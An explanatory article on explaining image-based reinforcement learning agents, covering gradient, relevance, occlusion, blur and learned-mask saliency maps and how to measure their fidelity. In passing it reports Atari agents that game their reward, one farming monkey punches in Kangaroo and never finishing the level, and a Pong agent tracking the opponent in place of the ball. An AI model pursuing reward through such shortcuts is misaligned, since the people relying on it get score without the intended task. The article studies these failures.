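# Explaining reinforcement learning agents that act from images: saliency maps, occlusion maps and reading the policy itself

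## What is there to explain about an agent that acts from images?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. In a video game the reward is usually the change in score. An agent that acts from images receives the state as a picture or a short sequence of pictures, and a neural network with a million or more adjustable weights usually turns those pictures into an action.

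Watching an agent play from images and noting its score doesn't reveal the rule it uses to choose its actions. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to recover that rule. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field.

### Policy, reward and value

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy can give either a single action for each observation or a probability for every action. A strategy is a looser idea. It is a pattern in the policy's behaviour over many steps, described in terms of objects and goals, such as "return the ball at a steep angle". Training adjusts the policy, but nobody writes a strategy into the network, so any strategy is a description that people supply afterwards and can get wrong.

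Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so agents learn from the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as one scored now. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to output Q-values directly from screen images. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, picks the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves to explore. Training moves each Q-value towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state.

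Q-values reflect both how good the situation is and how much the choice of action matters. The advantage captures only the effect of the choice, by measuring how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. Suppose that in the table-tennis game Pong the Q-values are 0.6 for moving up, 0.3 for staying and 0 for moving down, and that the policy picks each a third of the time. The average is 0.3, so the advantages are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Once the ball has passed the opponent, the Q-values are all high but nearly equal, so the advantages are close to zero.

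Actor-critic agents split the work along this line. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) brought them to deep networks in a widely used form. The actor outputs raw action scores (logits), which a standard formula converts into probabilities, and the critic outputs one number, the value of the state. The agent has no exact Q-values from which to compute an advantage, so it estimates one, as *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. It adds the discounted rewards of the next few steps to the critic's discounted value for the state it then reaches, and subtracts the critic's value for the starting state. A positive result raises the probability of the action it took. Anyone explaining such an agent has to choose which output to explain, because a patch of the image, such as the ball when it has just passed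 the opponent, can change the critic's estimate without changing the actor's choice.

### One frame on its way to an action

An Atari game draws 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in up to 128 colours. The agent's software first converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it. Mnih and colleagues scaled it to 110 × 84 and cropped an 84 × 84 square around the playing area; later pipelines, such as the one in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), resize the frame directly to 84 × 84. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. Some games draw certain objects only on alternate frames, so many pipelines merge two successive frames by keeping the larger value at each pixel.

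The software then stacks the last four processed frames into a block of 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity. The stack lets the network infer the ball's motion.

Convolutional layers come next. Each slides small grids of weights (filters) across the picture, and a filter responds to its pattern, an edge for instance, wherever the pattern occurs. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) gives the layer sizes of the standard DQN network of 2015:

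| Layer | What it does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Fully connected | combines all 3,136 numbers | 512 |
| Output | one Q-value per action | up to 18 |

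That comes to roughly 1.7 million weights, and none of them carries the label "ball" or "paddle".

These details limit which explanations can be true. Greyscale makes colours of equal brightness look the same, so "it avoids the red ghost" can't be literally right for this agent. Not all agents take a stack of frames, either. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studied actor-critic agents that receive one 80 × 80 frame at a time and carry a memory from step to step, so their actions depend partly on information that isn't in the current frame.

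### Why watching the agent play is not enough

An agent could play Pong by either of two made-up rules. The ball rule moves the agent's paddle towards the height of the ball, and the opponent rule moves it towards the height of the opponent's paddle. Heights are in pixels from the top of the screen.

| Frame | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Own paddle | Ball rule | Opponent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
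| 1 | 60 | 62 | 90 | up | up |
| 2 | 120 | 118 | 90 | down | down |
| 3 | 150 | 147 | 110 | down | down |
| 4 | 150 | 70 | 110 | down | up |

In the first three frames, the opponent follows the ball and the rules give the same output. A spectator could not tell which rule the agent is using from frames like these, however many they watched. The rules differ only in the fourth frame, where the opponent has stopped following the ball.

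This has happened with real agents. In Pong, the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They had trained an agent whose last stage is a decision tree over distances between named objects, and the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects and trained again, the new agent had to use the ball. In ordinary Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, the first agent averaged 17.2 points and the second 17.5.

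Then they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The first agent fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary neural network agents trained from pixels, even though saliency maps (pictures that score how much each part of an image influences the agent) had highlighted the ball and both paddles. The networks might have failed simply because they had never been shown a screen with a missing paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a second test that partly answers this objection. The opponent stays visible but freezes after each return, much like in frame 4 above, and performance still drops.

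Greydanus and colleagues created a similar problem on purpose. They trained one set of agents with extra pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred move, and a control set with random values in the same place. All the agents reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

An agent can even score well with no rule for reading the screen. The original Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) exploited this with a program called the Brute, which stores the histories it has played through and repeats the best one so far, rarely making a random move to look for something better. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points against 3,501 for DQN. The remedy was "sticky actions", which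 give the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's score dropped to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123.

Blüml and colleagues looked for this kind of brittleness across many games by making the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars. About 130 people practised on an original game and then played both versions, and human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. That is plausible, and there is good evidence for it in Pong. But a lower score alone doesn't show which shortcut an agent used, and in some games the score may have fallen only because the images were unlike any in the network's training.

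### Four questions an explanation may answer

*Where does the agent look?* This is shorthand for asking which parts of the image influence the network's output. Saliency maps address this question, but even a correct answer can explain little about the agent's policy, because "move towards the ball" and "move away from the ball" depend on the same pixels.

*What does it compute from what it sees?* The ball rule subtracts the paddle's height from the ball's and moves the paddle according to the sign. Finding this out requires policy inspection, which means reading the computation that produces the actions. This is easiest when the policy is a program graph, a network of named operations that a person can trace from image to action.

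*What would change its action?* Researchers can answer this by experiment, without looking inside the agent. They can cover some of the pixels, or they can change an object in the simulated game (a game-state intervention), which keeps the whole screen consistent with the change. The two methods can give different answers, because painting over the ball in Pong produces a screen with no ball, while moving the ball produces an ordinary screen.

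*How will the agent behave over a whole episode*, from the start of a game to its end? In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. One of Delfosse and colleagues' agents stayed at the bottom punching monkeys and never completed the level, yet it averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference score of 3,035. Each punch is a sensible response to the monkey in front of the kangaroo, and the failure appears only over many steps. Even someone who knew exactly how the agent chooses each action could not tell at a glance how an episode would go, because every action changes the next image.

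Saulières sorts the literature in a related way, by whether a method explains a single action, a particular sequence of play or the whole policy. A saliency map explains a single action, since it covers one decision on one frame. Anyone who infers a strategy from a few hundred maps is making their own generalisation. Greydanus and colleagues first thought their Pong agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen before shooting at the top. After seeing the maps, they replaced that explanation with another, which was also an interpretation.

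### Explaining afterwards, or building a policy to be read

A post hoc explanation is made after training, for a policy that wasn't designed to be readable. Saliency maps are post hoc, and so is distillation when it trains a simpler, readable model to imitate a finished network. The alternative is to restrict the policy from the start to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a program. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for this alternative, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

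Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept the distinction but write that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified. Researchers once thought attention weights, which some language models use to combine words, were inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this.

Their larger point is that people confuse two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. Fidelity, which Jacovi and Goldberg mostly call faithfulness, is how well it matches what the model computes. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible explanation with low fidelity may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction of reoffending. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because people who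 need the explanation don't already know how the model works.

Fidelity is harder to measure. When the explanation is a model that can act, a common measure is how often its decisions agree with the original's. But in the Pong table, a readable copy that follows the ball would agree with an opponent-following network on frames 1 to 3 and score 100% while giving the wrong reason. Agreement is stronger evidence of fidelity when the test includes frames where the competing rules lead to different actions. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating fidelity as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring fidelity as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions.

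### Why Atari, and what it leaves out

Most of the experiments on image-based agents use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned an emulator of the console into a test-bed with one interface for dozens of games. The games vary a lot, and their makers had no reason to favour any learning algorithm. By one count that Delfosse and colleagues reproduce, researchers use this test-bed more than the next eight combined.

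Atari games are also convenient for studying explanations. The screen shows a few flat, distinct objects that a person can name. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, so researchers can find the byte that holds the ball's position and overwrite it. The emulator can also save and exactly restore a moment of play, so they can test several changes from the same starting point. Delfosse and colleagues also took their agents' lists of objects from this memory, so they didn't have to detect objects in the image. When they simulated a less accurate detector, with 5% of objects missed and positions off by a few pixels, neural versions of their agents still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo.

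A camera supplies none of this. There is no byte to overwrite, and lighting, shadow and texture alter every pixel. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) measured some of the other differences by having a robot play Atari games with a real joystick and a camera pointed at the screen. About 165 milliseconds passed between an image appearing and the joystick responding, not counting the network's computing time, and the game kept running during the delay. Their network also receives a summary of its recent actions, which a map drawn over the image would not show.

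Javed and colleagues then moved trained policies to a second robot of identical build, and performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. They attributed the misses to tiny timing differences between the two machines. Reading the policy's weights could not have explained the misses, because the weights were the same on both robots.

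## How do saliency and occlusion maps score the parts of an image?

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its estimated effect on one output of the network, such as the Q-value of the action the agent chose. Some methods calculate these scores by working backwards from the output to the pixels through the network's weights. Others use only the network's inputs and outputs. They alter part of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes. A map made this way is called a perturbation map.

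Most of these methods were first used on image classifiers, networks that identify what a photograph shows. A classifier's output for "robin" depends only on whether the picture seems to contain a robin, but a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, and most of the formulas don't separate the two.

### Gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the gradient map for classifiers. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write out the version for a Q-network. The Q-value is a complicated function of the image, but very close to one particular image $s_0$ a straight-line approximation will do:

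$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{T}s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the Q-value rises as one pixel gets brighter. For the standard DQN, $w$ has 28,224 entries, and the map usually shows their absolute values. A network with several outputs has one such list per output, and the lists stack into a matrix called the Jacobian, so many papers use the term "Jacobian map".

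Gradient saliency maps are computed without removing anything from the image. The gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change in a pixel's brightness, so it can miss pixels that the network depends on heavily. Suppose one unit's output grows with the brightness of the ball until the ball is 20% grey, then stays constant. The gradient for a white ball is zero, even though deleting the ball would eliminate the signal.

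Greydanus and colleagues raise a different objection: a step along the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the score has a clear mathematical meaning but often no visual one. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in these maps by adding random noise to the image $N$ times and averaging the gradients:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x+\varepsilon_n}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

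Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 20 noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.1$.

### Dividing the output among the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the output itself, say a Q-value of 3, and shares it out. The output neuron starts with a relevance of 3. Each neuron $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ back to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $q_{ij}$:

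$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The shares add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the original 3.

The rule determines which contributions count. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its three inputs contributed 4, 2 and −3, the rule that Beylier and colleagues used for Atari counts only the positive contributions and gives the inputs 4, 2 and 0. For a simulated human arm, where inputs can be negative, they used another setting of the same rule. It doubles the positive shares and gives the negative contribution a negative share, so the inputs get 8, 4 and −6. Both sets add up to 6, but maps made with the Atari setting never show evidence against an action.

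Black pixels need special treatment. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which applied the method to an Atari Q-network, points out that a black background has the value zero, contributes zero, and would therefore get no relevance at all. The remedy is to use squared weights in the first layer:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

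This formula doesn't contain the pixel's value, so within the small window that a first-layer filter covers, the spread of relevance depends on the filter's weights and not on what the screen shows there. Fine detail in such a map is therefore less reliable than its broad layout.

Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version of a Pong-like game, most versions with two balls, and compared how much of each map's total score fell on objects. Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps put more than 60% of the total on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the objects. This makes relevance maps easier to read, but it isn't evidence that they are more accurate, because nobody knows what share the background should get.

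The same researchers also turn maps into numbers that they can compare between agents. For each labelled object $o$, they add up the scores of its pixels $P_o$ and average over a fixed set of images $X$, usually 50:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{p \in P_o} S_p(x)$$

A large object gets more of the total score just because it has more pixels, so comparing the same object's score between two agents is safer than comparing the ball's score with the brick wall's.

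### Maps that are part of the network

A designer can also build the map into the agent. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, used an attention layer. The first layers turn the frame into a 27 × 20 grid, and each cell holds a key (a list of numbers to match against) and a value (a list to pass on), both with the cell's position attached. A small network computes a query, $q$, from the agent's memory. The attention layer multiplies $q$ with every key $k_{ij}$ and applies the softmax, the formula that also turns logits into probabilities. The resulting 540 weights, $A_{ij} = e^{q\cdot k_{ij}} / \sum_{i'j'} e^{q\cdot k_{i'j'}}$, add up to one and form the map. Only the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{ij} A_{ij}v_{ij}$, goes on to the part that picks the action. The agent has four such maps, and a cell with zero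 weight in all of them passes nothing on at that step. To check that the faint areas didn't matter, Mott and colleagues zeroed every weight below a tenth of the largest, and scores on four games stayed broadly similar. But each cell already blends neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, so a bright cell doesn't correspond exactly to an influential patch of screen, and they warn that the maps may not fully explain what the agent does. The approach also can't explain an agent that was trained without the layer. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added an attention module to a standard network and got similar scores, so building in the map need not reduce performance.

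### Covering a patch

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it on classifiers: cover part of the picture, see what happens to the output, then cover the next part. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, state it for Q-networks. If $I$ is the original image, $I'$ the image with one square patch painted over, and $q$ the Q-value of the action to explain, every pixel in the patch gets the score

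$$S = q(I) - q(I')$$

The software they followed computes $1 - q(I')$ instead. The two scores differ only by a constant, so they produce the same picture once they are on a common scale. The score can be positive or negative, and a positive score means that the Q-value fell when the patch disappeared.

For an agent that receives four stacked frames, a "pixel" in Huber and colleagues' notation includes its values in all four, so a patch covers the same place in every frame. A fast ball is in a different place in each frame. A small patch over its latest position can therefore leave the earlier ones visible, and the network may still be able to work out where the ball is heading.

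### Blurring a region

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a perturbation that takes information away without putting new shapes in. They blur the image around one point and leave the rest sharp:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \bigl(1 - M(i,j)\bigr) + A(I_t,\sigma_A)\odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ is a copy of the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with $\sigma_A = 3$ pixels, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a bell-shaped spot centred on the point $(i,j)$, with variance 25, and it sets how much of the blurred copy shows through at each pixel. If its peak is 1, it falls to 0.61 five pixels from the centre and to 0.14 at ten pixels, so the sharp image fades into the blurred one without an edge. The paper describes the effect as adding uncertainty about position. For example, a blur near the ball still shows the network that something is there, but not exactly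 where.

Their agents have an actor and a critic, and each gets its own map. With $\pi_u$ for the actor's list of logits and $V$ for the critic's estimate of the state's value, the scores are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

One run of the network on a blurred image gives both scores, one for the actor and one for the critic. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues blur around only every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarge the resulting 16 × 16 grid to the size of the screen. They show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. Squaring removes the sign, so neither map shows whether a region raises or lowers the network's outputs.

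The subscript $1{:}t$ stands for all frames up to the present, and only the last frame is blurred. The agent's memory therefore keeps what it stored about the ball from earlier frames. A low score for the ball can mean that the agent ignores the ball, or that its memory already holds enough information to predict the ball's path. To test the memory itself, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory vector by 1% and measured the change in the policy, but this gives only one number per moment, not a map of the image.

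The blur score is related to the gradient map. When $I'$ is close to $I$, the change in an output is roughly the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two images. The blur score therefore measures the slope of the network's output in one direction, towards a slightly blurred version of the same scene. The authors suspect that this restriction is why their maps are easier to interpret than gradient maps.

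### What counts as removing something

Every perturbation map depends on what replaces the covered part of the image. A black patch over empty space on a black background leaves the image unchanged, so that space scores exactly zero. Blurring an area of uniform color has no effect either. Yet an empty space can be the reason for an action, as when an open corridor lets Pac-Man escape. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) list this problem among the limits of their own method in *Explain Your Move*, since an empty file in chess can matter as much as a piece. Mott and colleagues make the same criticism of perturbation maps in general.

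A grey patch has the opposite problem, because on a black screen it adds a new object with four sharp edges. The network may react to the patch itself rather than to the loss of what it covers. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that makes a classifier more confident that an image contains an elephant.

Blur avoids the edges, but how much it removes depends on the size of the object. With $\sigma_A = 3$, a single bright pixel on black drops to about 2% of its brightness and almost disappears, while the middle of a thick wall of bricks hardly changes. A blur map can therefore rank a ball above a wall partly because the blur removes more of the ball.

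Patch size also affects the scores. A one-pixel patch leaves a paddle recognisable, so each of the paddle's pixels may score near zero even if the agent depends on it completely. A ten-pixel patch may hide both the paddle and the ball, and its score then can't show which one mattered. Huber and colleagues tried every size from 1 to 10, in black and in grey, and the choice had a large effect on how well the maps did in their fidelity tests. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their agents were sensitive to both black and blur, so they used a constant fill and had to pick a different constant for each game.

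There is probably no neutral way to fill in the covered part of an image. A paddle may score highly because the agent relies on it, or just because a screen without a paddle is unlike any the agent saw in training.

### Hiding many parts at once

Covering one region at a time fails when two regions carry the same information. Suppose an output is 1 when at least one of two cues is visible and 0 when both are hidden. Hiding either cue alone doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero. A Pong agent could easily use the ball and the opponent's paddle this way, because they are almost always at the same height.

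RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) hides random combinations. The program draws a coarse grid, keeps each cell with probability $p$ and blacks out the others, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image so that the edges become soft. It does this $N$ times, and the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $M_i(\lambda)$ is the brightness that mask $i$ leaves at that pixel. In effect this is the average Q-value over the masks that kept the pixel visible. With $p = 0.5$ in the two-cue example, and masks that hide each cue entirely or not at all, a pixel inside a cue scores 1, because the output is always 1 when that cue is visible. A pixel elsewhere scores 0.75, since both cues vanish in a quarter of the masks. So the cues stand out, although they stand out from 0.75 and not from zero. The masks are random,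 so two runs give slightly different maps.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) starts by cutting the image into superpixels, patches of similar colour that ideally follow the outlines of objects. It then makes perhaps a thousand copies of the image with different combinations of superpixels set to black, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$q(I_z) \approx b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

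Here $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in the copy and 0 if it is black. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weight $w_j$ is the score of the whole superpixel. In the two-cue example, a fit that counts all combinations equally gives each cue a weight of 0.5. Because all pixels in a superpixel share one score, the sharp outlines in a LIME map come from the program that divided the image into superpixels and are not evidence of how precisely the network locates features.

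Other researchers train a second network to find a good mask. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, want the mask to let through as little of the image as possible while the agent acts the same as it would on the original. For an image $s$, a mask $m$ and an agent $f$, this means keeping the sum of the mask's entries small while $f(m \odot s) \approx f(s)$. Zuo and colleagues also want the discarded part, when shown to the agent on its own, to make all actions about equally likely.

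Occlusion removes a region to test whether it is necessary, whereas these learned masks remove everything else to find regions that are sufficient. In the two-cue example, either cue is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a mask trained to be small would show one cue and leave the other dark. A reader could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the dark cue.

### Whole objects instead of pixels

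Iyer and colleagues argue that people can't do much with a cloud of bright pixels and need to know which objects matter. Their program first finds the objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of each object over the screen and looking for places where it fits. It then paints over one object $o$ at a time in the background colour and compares the Q-values:

$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

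This is the occlusion formula with an object-shaped patch, so there is no need to guess the patch size. In the paper's interpretation, a positive $w_o$ marks a "good" object, which brings future reward, and a negative one marks a "bad" object, such as a ghost whose disappearance would raise the Q-value. That interpretation is a little too strong, since the Q-value may also fall just because the altered screen is unfamiliar. The method also can't score anything without a template, which could include a wall or a score display, however much it influences the agent.

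With $k$ objects, Iyer and colleagues put the cost at $2k$ runs of the network. Since the original image needs only one run, $k+1$ are enough. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes the same maps, likewise says that the cost grows with the number of objects. For most other perturbations it grows with the fineness of the map or the number of random samples:

| Method | What stands in for removal | Runs of the network for one map |
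|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a tiny change in brightness | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad, 20 copies | a tiny change, averaged over noisy copies | 20 forward, 20 backward |
| Relevance propagation | nothing | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion, 84 × 84 image, 4 × 4 patches side by side | flat black or grey | 441 + 1 |
| Blur, 80 × 80 image, every fifth pixel | local smearing | 256 + 1 |
| RISE | random soft-edged black areas | 500 to 3,000 in Huber and colleagues' tests |
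| LIME | black superpixels in random combinations | 1,000 to 3,000 in the same tests |
| Object masking, $k$ objects | background colour | $k$ + 1 |
| Learned mask | black or a constant | 1 run of the mask network, after training it |

Sliding the 4 × 4 patch one pixel at a time, so that patches overlap, would take 6,561 runs, plus one on the unaltered image. A modern graphics card can process many altered images together, so the number of runs is only a rough guide to the waiting time.

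### What affects the reward and what decides the action

All these methods need a number to track, and for agents the choice of number can matter more than the choice of perturbation. Take an agent with three actions that picks the one with the highest Q-value, and an image with two regions, A and B:

| Image | Q-values | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 1 | first |
| Region A hidden | 2, 0, 0 | first |
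| Region B hidden | 2.5, 2.6, 1 | second |

Region A might be a display of the remaining lives. Hiding it lowers the agent's estimate of every action's value by the same amount, so the agent still picks the same action, whereas hiding region B changes which action it picks.

For a Q-network, Huber and colleagues replace the logits in Greydanus and colleagues' actor score with the Q-values. Region A then gets a score of $\tfrac12(1^2+1^2+1^2) = 1.5$ and region B gets $\tfrac12(0.5^2+1.6^2+0^2) \approx 1.41$. The occlusion drop for the first action is $3-2 = 1$ for A and $3-2.5 = 0.5$ for B. Both methods rank A first, although only hiding B changes the action, so a map can correctly show what affects the expected reward and still mislead about what decides the action.

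The occlusion score can miss a region that decides the agent's action. If hiding a region left the first action's Q-value at 3 and raised the second's from 1 to 4, the agent would switch to the second action, but the region would score zero because the first action's Q-value did not drop. Gradient maps, relevance propagation, RISE and LIME have the same problem when researchers apply them to a single Q-value, because none of them compares it with the Q-values of the other actions.

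The problem can also affect agents with a separate actor. Adding the same amount to all logits leaves the action probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So if the numbers in the table were logits, hiding A would have no effect on behaviour but would still score 1.5. The same squared difference computed on the probabilities is 0 for A and about 0.13 for B, which reverses the ranking. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps, while Mott and colleagues used probabilities for the blur maps of their own agents. Two maps both called "policy saliency" can therefore rank the same region differently.

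Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to deal with this. Their motivating example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing her ruins White's prospects whatever the move, so the older scores mark her as important. SARFA begins by turning the Q-values into relative ones with a softmax, and measures how far the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ drops when a feature disappears and the state $s$ becomes $s'$:

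$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

A change that affects all actions equally cancels out. In the example, the first action's share is 0.787 both in the original image and with A hidden, so $\Delta p = 0$. Hiding B lowers it to 0.430, so $\Delta p = 0.357$.

The next step checks whether the perturbation has also reshuffled the other actions. SARFA applies a softmax to those actions alone, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$, and compares it before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit, so a simple formula squeezes it into a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1:

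$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

The second and third actions start out even, at 0.5 each. With B hidden they stand at 0.832 and 0.168, which gives $D_{KL} \approx 0.240$ and $K \approx 0.806$. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low whenever either part is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

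Region A scores 0 and region B scores 0.495. Huber and colleagues write the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, which gives 0.489 for region B. SARFA works with any perturbation and needs no runs beyond those the perturbation takes, but it needs the values of all actions. The formula makes sense only when $\Delta p$ is positive, so it gives no useful score for features that count against the chosen action.

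The first part of the score is well justified, but the second is more debatable. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn leaves the value of the chosen bishop move unchanged and makes a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues conclude that the pawn is irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. But choosing a move involves comparing it with others, so someone who asks why Stockfish preferred this move to another might well want to hear about the pawn. The same problem arises with region B. Hiding it changes the action mainly because the second action's value jumps from 1 to 2.6, and the $K$ term lowers B's score for that reason. Puri and colleagues tested the score on 100 chess puzzles, where the harmonic mean matched three experts' opinion of the important pieces better than either part alone or other ways of combining them. This agreement with good chess players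 is evidence of the maps' plausibility but not of their fidelity.

SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every Q-value in the example by ten doesn't change the agent's behavior, and it still switches actions when B disappears. But the three Q-values are now nearly equal, so the softmax gives the actions similar probabilities, and B's score falls from 0.495 to about 0.06. A SARFA map may therefore be faint just because the game's rewards are small.

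A simpler remedy is to apply the same occlusion formula to the advantage, defined here as an action's Q-value minus the average Q-value of the three actions. The first action's advantage is 1.33 in the original image. It stays at 1.33 when A is removed and falls to 0.47 when B is removed, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.87. Dividing the rewards by ten divides all these scores by ten, which does not change the map's pattern.

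## What have the maps revealed about agents' strategies?

The best-known findings come from Greydanus and colleagues, who made blur maps of agents playing Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They trained each agent for 40 million frames with A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the game in parallel (here, 20). The network has four convolutional layers followed by a recurrent layer of 256 units, which is the agent's memory. All three agents scored well above human level. The researchers made videos of three 2,000-frame episodes with the maps laid over the game and noted what stood out, so their findings are visual observations rather than statistics.

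### Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached and the agent moved into place, the map was bright on the agent's own paddle and almost dark elsewhere, even on the ball. After the shot, only the ball was bright. From these maps, the researchers concluded that the agent was not luring its opponent out of position, as they had first thought.

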